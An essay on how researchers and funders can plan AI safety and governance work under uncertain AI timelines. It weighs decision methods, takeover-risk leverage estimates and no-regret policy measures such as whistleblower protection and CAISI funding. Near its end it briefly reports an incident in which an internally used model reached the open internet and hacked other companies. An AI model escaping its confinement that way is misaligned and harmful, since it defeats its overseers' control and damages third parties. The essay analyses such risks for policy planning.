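Anderson and Zachary describe a middle way in which the planner gives a range of probabilities, or merely says that one scenario is less likely than another. The planner then works out the lowest expected value each option could have within those limits. Suppose the funder thinks fast takeoff is between 30% and 50% likely and again splits the rest evenly. The fast bet's expected value could be as low as 3.7 and the slow bet's as low as 3.5, so robust work is the safest choice. If the range were 50% to 70%, the fast bet would be worth at least 5.5 and the funder should take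 it.

### Can anyone choose without probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too poor to use at all (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). A forecaster can justify a probability from records of similar events, as car insurers do, or from a reliable model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have neither, so they are guessing, and their guesses vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

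Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Establishing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such forecasts. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advise policymakers to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong.

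The usual reply is that any choice implicitly weights the scenarios. If the medium and slow scenarios are equally likely, a funder who picks robust work in the example is acting as if fast takeoff were between 29% and 44% likely. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar result for a choice between an existing policy and a new one whose value is uncertain. A planner who uses minimax regret makes the same choice as one who assumes the new policy's value is halfway between its lowest and highest possible values.

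Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also gives some scenarios more weight than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open releases of AI models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their recommendation makes sense only if such a superintelligence is fairly unlikely. They have also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, asks "by how much?" One reader of the original essay agreed that policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be worthwhile if it is high.

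Hickman also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Two days before the second forecast, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This is reasonable evidence that forecasters can follow a developing crisis when new reports arrive every week. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast extinction, for which there may be no comparable stream of evidence until very late.

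The reply about weighting is correct, but it doesn't prove that planners need exact probabilities. Choosing robust work commits the funder only to a probability somewhere within a 15-point range. Savage later proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. But Anderson and Zachary point out that some of the assumptions behind such theorems are less likely to hold in long-term planning.

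Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much stronger against regulation than against research funding. They limit it to public policy, accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, and think AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction. Takeoff speed is somewhere between the two in difficulty. Nobody has observed a takeoff, but researchers can already measure parts of the process, such as how much AI speeds up their own work. A government that wants to ban open models needs a better justification than a foundation that wants to pay for a study of fast takeoff, because the study restricts nobody's freedom. The foundation can reasonably use rough probabilities if it also checks whether other plausible ones would change its decision.

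### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a systematic way to do that checking. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They asked which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019), Lempert describes using computers to stress-test strategies over a very large number of plausible futures, without trying to improve predictions.

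*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how to test a plan against many possible futures. Participants first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and search the results for conditions in which the plan fails. Finally, the participants decide whether it is worth changing the plan to deal with those conditions, and repeat the process with the new version.

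A Californian water agency used the method to re-examine a plan it had made in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than originally estimated. The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, but the high costs came from a combination of three: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency could then concentrate on what to do if those three things happened together, without having to settle how the whole climate would change.

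The method is especially good at exposing unnoticed assumptions that decide the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Official forecasters predicted that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the conclusion. An AI governance researcher could use the same method to check a proposal for assumptions such as "the leading company will always be American".

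Full robust decision making requires a definition of failure, plausible ranges for the uncertain quantities, and a model that connects actions with results. AI governance mostly lacks the model. Davidson and the AI Futures Project have modelled how quickly AI might improve, but nobody has a credible way to calculate how much a paper on licensing would reduce the harm from AI. Researchers can still ask what they would have to believe to reject a project, as the thresholds of 2/7 and 4/9 illustrate. However, a count of cases is not a probability, since a plan that fails in only 30 of 200 cases is still a bad plan if those 30 are the likely ones.

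### Waiting and keeping options open

The methods so far treat the choice as final. If the funder could wait until the scenario was clear and then fund the best project for it, with no value lost to the delay, the expected value would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.2. That is 3.2 more than the expected value of robust work. This difference is the option value of waiting, and it is the most the funder should pay for the chance to wait.

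In practice, waiting will probably be worth much less. If a fast takeoff is over before a new project can help, the 10 in the calculation becomes 0 and waiting is worth 4.2, less than starting robust work immediately. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until it is too late for any but the crudest responses. He compares a minister who picks the timeline he likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Sarma and colleagues agree that watching and adjusting may be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

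The funder can keep some of the option value by funding the bets in the right order. Suppose it pays for the fast bet now and switches to the slow bet if takeoff turns out not to be fast, by which time the slow bet has lost 40% of its value. The expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 5.4, or about 6.5. This would still beat robust work even if the slow bet kept only a quarter of its value. It works because a slow takeoff leaves time to change plans and a fast one doesn't. It works badly for projects that need a decade, such as founding a field. It can also fail if people have stopped listening to researchers who spent years warning of a fast takeoff that never came.

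To estimate option value, a planner needs to know what evidence is likely to arrive, how soon, and how long a response would take. The Californian water agency could estimate these fairly well. RAND tested a version of the agency's plan that kept the same first steps but compared projected supply with demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap grew too large. Lempert and colleagues report that this change alone cut the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more water recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. Five-year reviews make sense for rainfall, but under several current AI forecasts the entire takeoff would happen between two reviews.

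### Planning a sequence of measures

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a planning method for keeping options open. Planners first define success and list the measures that might achieve it. They then estimate when each measure will no longer be enough (its sell-by date) in each scenario. Next they map the possible sequences of measures, showing which ones could take over when another reaches its sell-by date. They use this map to choose what to do now, what to postpone, and which small steps will keep the postponed measures possible. They also choose which signposts to monitor and what values should trigger a change of plan.

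Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified plan for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years and that improvements could add about 10. The country might eventually have to raise the lake's level substantially, but not before 2080. The government could therefore postpone the expensive work while limiting building outside the dikes, so that it could still raise the water later. It could also fund research on crops that tolerate drought or salt, in case farmers have to use less fresh water.

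Researchers might write a plan for AI that starts with companies testing their own models voluntarily. They could estimate that voluntary testing will no longer be enough once AI does most of the research inside those companies, and draft a law on compulsory testing well before then. The draft would take little work and could save months when legislators need it.

Planners using this method need a precise goal, a good estimate of how long each measure will last and enough warning to change course. Even in the Dutch case the estimates were uncertain. Haasnoot and colleagues report that newer model results raised the estimated life of current policy from about 30 years to about 50, for a goal of no more than one water shortage in ten years. They add that officials sometimes prefer to keep goals vague, and that large natural swings in river flow make it hard to tell when the climate has changed.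 The warning also has to come early, because work on the next measure must begin well before the current one stops being adequate.

All these problems would be worse in a fast takeoff, when several measures could expire within one session of a parliament. A trigger is also useless if nobody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy, even though AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years. Adaptive pathways therefore suit a slow takeoff much better than a fast one.

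### When should a funder back several bets?

A foundation can usually pay for more than one project, and so can a research field as a whole. This matters because the first few researchers on a neglected question tend to find the most important things, and later ones add less. Suppose that the value of each project grows with the square root of the effort put into it. Half the effort then produces about 71% of the full value, and a funder who splits its money evenly between the two bets gets:

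- about 7.1 in a fast takeoff (0.71 × 10)
- about 4.9 in a medium one (0.71 × 7)
- about 6.4 in a slow one (0.71 × 9)

The two bets together have an expected value of about 6.2, compared with 5 for putting everything into robust work. Either bet alone could be worth nothing, but together they are worth at least 4.9. A portfolio can therefore be robust even if none of its projects is.

Robust work is still worth funding. A funder that divided its money equally among all three projects would get about 8.7, 6.9 and 8.1 in the three scenarios, which is better in every case than splitting it between the two bets. Much of the gain comes from not spending too much on any one project. The bets add protection because they do well in different scenarios.

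Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including very capable AI before 2030. It therefore calls for safety measures that developers can apply whenever they become necessary, alongside basic research that could take many years but might make AI much safer. Sarma and colleagues admit that much of what they recommend would come too late on the shortest timelines, but still consider it valuable as part of a portfolio.

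Individual researchers can specialise if the field as a whole has a good mix of work. Someone who is excellent at writing emergency procedures does not also have to study hospital licensing, as long as somebody else does. But researchers need to know what others are working on before they can fill the gaps. In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that he suspects people already trying to make the AI transition go well may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it, but he can't be sure because it is hard to see the full range of their work.

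Splitting effort is a poor strategy for a very small group. One researcher who divides the week between two subjects may never learn either well enough to contribute much. Even if half the effort produced half the value, the two bets would yield 5, 3.5 and 4.5 across the three scenarios, for an expected value of 4.4. Robust work would still be the better choice.

High fixed costs have a similar effect. Suppose each project spends 30% of the total budget on recruitment and legal advice before it produces anything, and value grows with the square root of what is left. The two bets then have a combined expected value of about 3.9, compared with 4.2 for robust work alone. A small foundation in this position should probably choose one project and rely on other funders to cover the rest.

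Diversifying across scenarios can also fail because a policy that helps in one can do harm in another. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes compromise between their view of AI as a normal technology and the fear of superintelligence unlikely to work. Restricting access to powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate the market and make society more fragile. Encouraging open models would have the opposite effects. A funder can safely pay for research on both policies, since a government may need to understand either. But paying one group to campaign for restrictions and another against them would mostly waste the money, so a funder has to decide which scenario it takes more seriously before it funds campaigns.

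## Should short timelines get more weight than their probability?

A funder that sees a 20% chance of AI transforming the world within three years might reserve 20% of its budget for that scenario. Many people who work on AI risk would reserve far more, because they think effort does more good, or has more leverage, if timelines are short. The funder can account for this by multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage. If effort had three times as much leverage in the early scenario, that scenario would score 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the later ones 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early scenario would then get 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, of the budget.

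The usual argument that work on short timelines has extra leverage is that early AI would be both neglected and dangerous. If AI arrives soon, few governments or foundations will have done much about it, so one more capable person makes a bigger difference. Companies will also have had less time to learn how to control their systems. A project that cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth lowers it by 4 percentage points if the risk is 40%, but by only 1 point if it is 10%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety had focused too much on optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones. In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt added that plans for the near future are easier to get right because less will have changed by the time anyone uses them.

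### Takeover and the future after it

In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor accept that early AI is neglected and dangerous, but think the usual argument for giving short timelines extra weight leaves out too much. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

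- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Governments have barely adopted AI, no binding international agreement exists, and better software drives a rapid takeoff. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China might. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and takeoff is probably slower.
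- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour while it happens.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, and the other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. They call these takeover impact and trajectory impact:

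takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

Arguments for giving short timelines extra weight usually consider only the reduction in risk. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the people who remain in control go on to build a dictatorship, and improving a future without a takeover is worth less if a takeover will probably happen anyway. A higher risk of takeover therefore raises the leverage of work to prevent one but lowers the leverage of nearly all other work. Suppose a project would raise the value of a future without a takeover by 2 points out of 100. The project is worth 1.6 points if the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, but only 1.2 points if the chance is 60%.

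Longer timelines also give people time to gather resources. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times its present size after eight years, unless it fizzled out or drifted from its aims. But others would have more time too, and by 2035 governments might be spending so much on the problem that an extra researcher or grant would add little.

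### How much better is a later date?

To estimate the value of a future without an AI takeover, the two authors separately guessed the probability of clearing each of four hurdles, and each multiplied their own four numbers together. Each probability is conditional on humanity having cleared the hurdles above it.

| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
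| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They avoid locking in bad ideas and can strike deals with people who want other things | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

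MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are only about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because he sets a stricter standard for good values. Only the ratios between dates affect leverage, so this disagreement matters less than it seems to. Both give 2035 the highest value, and they conclude that the future is worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, and correcting this would reduce the largest gap from 93% to about 75% without changing the order of the dates.

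If the future is worth 50% more on medium timelines (2035) than on short ones (2027), cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point on medium timelines does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points on short ones. Someone who could cut the risk by 2 points on short timelines but only 1 point on medium ones would therefore do more good if timelines are short. On Taylor's own numbers, the break-even reduction on short timelines is about 1.3 points.

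MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plan for the short end of that range, because skilled people will be scarce if AI comes early. Funders should plan for the long end, because new organisations can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and a slow takeoff might let funders hire AI researchers in almost unlimited numbers.

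They think trajectory work has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more, mainly because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on long timelines. They are less sure of this recommendation because they can't tell whether such work would achieve more or less per person. People in AI safety now have friends and former colleagues at the leading companies, but they would have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

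Their category of trajectory work is also too broad for the same advice to suit everyone in it. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% on short timelines, 10% on medium ones and 7% on long ones. Both authors argue that a higher risk of takeover leaves more to prevent. If the same is true of coups, research on preventing AI-assisted coups may have its greatest leverage on short timelines. Their advice to look past 2035 better suits research on how societies should settle deep moral disagreements, which nobody is likely to finish by 2027.

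### How far do the estimates depend on judgement?

China has a large effect on the result. Taylor guesses that the chance of China gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other country, rises from 10% on short timelines to 30% on medium and 50% on long ones. In Taylor's estimate, half of those cases end with fewer than 20 people in control. For 2045, this adds 25 percentage points of risk, compared with about 2 points from a coup in a dominant United States.

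If Chinese dominance in 2045 instead carried the same 7% risk as American dominance, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from 75% to about 94%, and 2045 would become the best of the three dates on that hurdle. It would still trail 2035 overall because of the two hurdles about values and ideas, but the authors partly relied on assumptions about China for those too.

Those assumptions are open to dispute. China is already ruled by one party, which is some reason to expect power to end up in few hands. But there is little evidence for forecasting how China will be governed in 2045, and an American company or president with a decisive lead might also refuse to share it. MacAskill credits Taylor with an argument in China's favour, which is that if AI spreads persuasive falsehoods around the world, a state that controls information might protect its people's thinking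 better than an open society could.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 depends just as much on judgement. Most of it comes from the two hurdles about values and ideas, where Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses". Both authors originally expected the longest timelines to have the most valuable future, but changed their minds during the exercise. They admit that they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day.

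Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable probabilities applies here, and a 30% difference between products of four guesses is not a good reason to change a career or a budget. The equations are more useful than the numbers. A researcher who expects to do ten times as much good in the 2027 scenario can ignore the appendix, because no plausible version of it would reverse a tenfold difference, but one who expects to do 20% more good has no clear answer.

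### Hedging without betting

Ord reaches a similar position without estimating the value of the future. In the Forethought essay, he recommends hedging against early AI by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little, whereas specialists in AI risk may already be betting on early AI by planning as though it will come early.

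A group that bets on short timelines would give up work that takes a long time to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, foundational research, completing a doctorate, changing career, rising through a large institution and training students. Several of these can grow for years. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but he now thinks the book is one of the best things he has done.

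Ord picked these successes himself, and he began all of them when nearly everyone expected AI later than they do now. But his earlier calculation, in which a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value, doesn't depend on them. He then lowers that figure because AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later. If work done today were worth twice as much as the same work done in five years, the book would keep only 40% of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

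Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI came later than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI came early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since a team that forms to deal with early AI can move on to other problems. But they add that some work for long timelines has to start now because nobody can make up the lost years later.

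Another reader doubted that work for short timelines does so little harm if AI arrives late. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies have pushed the technology forward after reasoning that powerful AI may come soon, so safety-minded people had better build it first. This is a good objection to building AI faster, but it applies much less to writing an emergency plan for a ministry.

The counterargument Greenblatt found most sympathetic is close to MacAskill and Taylor's view. If a large share of the work should go towards improving the future rather than preventing AI takeover, and if that work has more leverage on long timelines, then more people should plan for later dates. He was not persuaded of either premise, but called himself very uncertain. So the two sides could agree on a forecast and still recommend different careers.

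### Do these conclusions survive the November forecasts?

Both pieces came out before November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance a little below 50% and warned that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. The table shows how a rising probability of early AI affects Ord's book. It leaves out his deduction for neglectedness, which would make each requirement stricter.

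| Chance of transformative AI within five years | Share of the book's value that remains | How much better the book must be than work that pays off at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord's estimate) | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |

Someone who fully accepts the November forecast might choose 80% or more. For them, a few books would still be worth writing, but Ord's guess that slow work is the better choice about half the time would be much too high. For someone who chooses 50%, slow work is still reasonable whenever it is clearly better than the alternatives.

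The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would lengthen timelines, so books, fields and institutions would matter again. They would have plenty of work to do, such as helping to decide when the pause should end. The five-year probability relevant to a book is therefore lower than a forecast of unrestricted development suggests. How much lower depends on politics, which the forecasters' models leave out.

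MacAskill and Taylor set aside the probability of each scenario, so a new forecast doesn't contradict their estimates of leverage, but it does expose a limit to their advice. They wrote in January that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, and AI that automates research in 2027 would be at most 13 months away. Few projects could be finished before then. Leverage in that scenario would be great for people who can deliver something within months and almost nonexistent for people who need two years.

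The November evidence may also make the medium scenario worse than MacAskill and Taylor assumed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treated METR's findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that AI progress will accelerate to superintelligence once AI research is automated. If he is right, even AI that arrives in 2035 might improve too quickly for institutions to adapt as they hope. That would remove some of the advantage of waiting, especially for funders who hope to hire AI labour during a slow takeoff.

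### A student, a policy researcher and a funder

A doctoral student starting a five-year degree now would finish at the end of 2031. If the doctorate would make the student's work three times as valuable as the best immediate job, it is worth starting unless the chance of transformative AI by then exceeds two thirds. The doctorate is clearly worth starting on Ord's forecast, and probably not on the November forecast. But many students have no good immediate alternative. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if transformative AI comes early, it will reward people who already know the field, so a newcomer who leaves university to advise legislators may have little to offer them in 2027.

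Most students can avoid an all-or-nothing choice. They can plan a thesis as a series of papers that are each useful on their own, write the most urgent ones first, and take leave if a ministry or testing institute needs them. Someone with a year left has a stronger reason to finish than someone about to start, because far less can happen before the degree becomes useful.

The case for extra weight on short timelines is much stronger for a senior policy researcher. Say the researcher gives the 2035 scenario a 30% chance and could cut takeover risk by 1 point in it. If the 2027 scenario has a 10% chance, the researcher would have to cut the risk there by 4.5 points to do as much expected good, given that the future is worth 50% more in the 2035 scenario. If the 2027 scenario has a 45% chance, 1 point is enough. Someone who already knows the relevant officials and company staff can plausibly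 do better than that, since such people would be scarce. The researcher can also turn to slower work if the 2027 scenario doesn't happen, like the funder in the earlier example who paid for the fast-takeoff bet first.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, goes much further. He thinks most people in AI safety who are not technical researchers should switch to work that could produce a pause or a severe slowdown within 6–12 months. He wants them to persuade AI companies directly or lobby for action by California, and to turn to the federal government if a much more serious AI incident occurs. His advice follows if a pause in that period is necessary and achievable. It is weaker for a researcher who is good at drafting rules and bad at lobbying, and there may be few useful roles for hundreds of newcomers to the same campaign.

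A better test for such a researcher's plans comes from Mowshowitz, who rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 may allow, and any plan that would fail and has no fallback if the crucial events come later. A researcher could spend the next year on emergency powers and outside access to AI companies while continuing one slower project. They should also avoid telling officials that 2027 is certain. Ord warns that people may dismiss the whole subject if a widely publicised date passes without incident. The researcher would need those officials' trust in 2030.

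A funder has less reason to follow the November forecast fully. Suppose a given sum reduces risk only half as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, because there are too few people to hire. If the future is also worth 50% more on medium timelines, the money does three times as much good in the 2035 scenario, so the funder should favour 2027 only if it is more than three times as likely. With Mowshowitz's probability of just under 50% for 2027, the funder would have to give 2035 less than about a 16% chance.

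That comparison applies to most of a large budget, not to every grant. Paying an experienced team to drop other work for six months requires no recruitment, and the first few million dollars spent this way probably do far more than the average dollar. A funder can make those grants immediately and keep most of its money for later. It should also check its investments. Shares in today's leading AI companies would probably do well if AI comes early, when there is least time to spend the proceeds. They could collapse in the longer scenarios where MacAskill and Taylor think money has the most leverage.

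## Which governance measures help in every scenario?

A researcher who can't decide how much weight to give the possibility that advanced AI arrives early can look for measures that would be worth having whenever it arrives. Four groups of writers with different expectations have published lists of such measures.

In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI wherever it occurs. They call three categories of resilience policy "no regret" because they would help whatever AI becomes. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and a fair labour market. The second builds knowledge and skill, for instance by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third covers direct protections, such as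 early warning systems and whistleblower laws. Narayanan and Kapoor left open models, competition and having a variety of regulators off the no-regret list because of the risk from a superintelligence.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement signed in November 2025 by contributors to both papers, including three from *AI 2027*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Its six policy points include more alignment research and a rule that today's AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

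In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that governments will eventually have to regulate it. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. The strategy is radical because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it.

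IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank that published the longest list in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support the development of tools for "pacing" automated AI research. IFP proposed 23 preparatory measures that it thinks meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
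- They do little to slow the spread of existing AI.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI research is never automated.
- They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Asterisk statement | Winter and Bullock | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for including a measure | Helps whatever AI becomes | Both camps accept it | Prepares government at little cost to innovation | Meets the five criteria |
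| Transparency about safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical staff in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations of AI models | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Research on AI risks or alignment | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
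| Legal protection for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protecting models from theft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free press and fair labour markets | Yes | No | No | No |
| No AI control of critical systems | No | Yes | No | No |
| No broad federal ban on state AI laws | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chip export controls, more electricity, technology for checking how rivals use AI chips | No | No | No | Yes |

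Four measures appear on every list. Evaluations appear on three, and Narayanan and Kapoor's early warning systems would hardly work without them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts advising California's governor, recommended much the same measures: transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful events. The experts chose these after studying how governments had handled the internet, consumer products and energy.

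This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write two of the four lists, so the lists are not independent. Agreement also shows only that people in different camps find a measure acceptable. None of the lists includes an estimate of how much harm a whistleblower law or an incident database would prevent.

Proposals that share a label also differ in some details. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish general information and send sensitive details to a government agency in confidence. IFP generally prefers publication, but it wants Congress to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the rules that companies train their models to follow. Companies could choose whether to reveal how much of their research AI does. The signatories of the Asterisk statement want news of the latest capabilities to reach the public quickly because they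 fear a secret intelligence explosion.

Researchers could do useful work on these details because existing laws leave gaps. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model used inside the company reached the open internet and hacked other companies. California's special protection for AI whistleblowers covers only staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who noticed a danger while doing other work might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law and so may not cover a warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

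### Why state capacity takes years to build

State capacity is the staff, skills, information and legal authority that let a government act competently. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience depends on state capacity. Governments have to pay for defences, run early warning systems and tell hospitals and power companies about new threats in time for them to act.

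The United States was poorly prepared in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed that AI could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and financial officials called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos.

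Winter and Bullock expect capacity to take years to build because governments must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write powers that are flexible and lawful. Federal salaries stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay, and hiring is slow, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Legislation can take even longer, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

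Each part of state capacity also depends on the others. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into banks' computer systems. Officials need information from the company to learn that the model exists, skilled staff to test it, and legal authority to insist on changes if it is dangerous. An agency without experts will miss the warning signs in the company's reports. Experts also need access to new models, or they will have little to do and may leave. Without legal authority, the agency has to rely on the company to share information and fix problems voluntarily. Legislators, though, are reluctant to give powers to an agency that lacks the skill to use them.

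America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models, has able staff but little authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. But no official or company was legally required to follow CAISI's advice. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

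CAISI is also small. According to Transformer, its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, which implies a British budget of nearly $90 million. Winter and Bullock put the funding ratio at roughly ten, perhaps because they leave out a loan that makes up a third of CAISI's funding.

| Institute | Money per year | Status |
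|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million | $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year loan |
| CAISI, House committee's bill | $20 million | Would apply from 2027 to 2032 |
| CAISI, president's request for 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not agreed a budget |
| CAISI, IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Enough for basic tests and standards |
| CAISI, IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | 184 staff |
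| UK AI Security Institute | Nearly $90 million | Estimated from the ratio to CAISI |

Most of IFP's $84 million figure is pay. At about $350,000 each, including benefits and similar costs, 184 people cost $64.4 million. Adding 10% for overheads brings the total to $70.8 million, and adding 18% to that for outside contracts and computing power brings it to about $84 million. The $5.7 million for computing power would buy only one of the larger AI systems that IFP prices at over $3 million, so the institute would still rely on companies or other agencies for much of its testing. IFP treats $84 million as a minimum.

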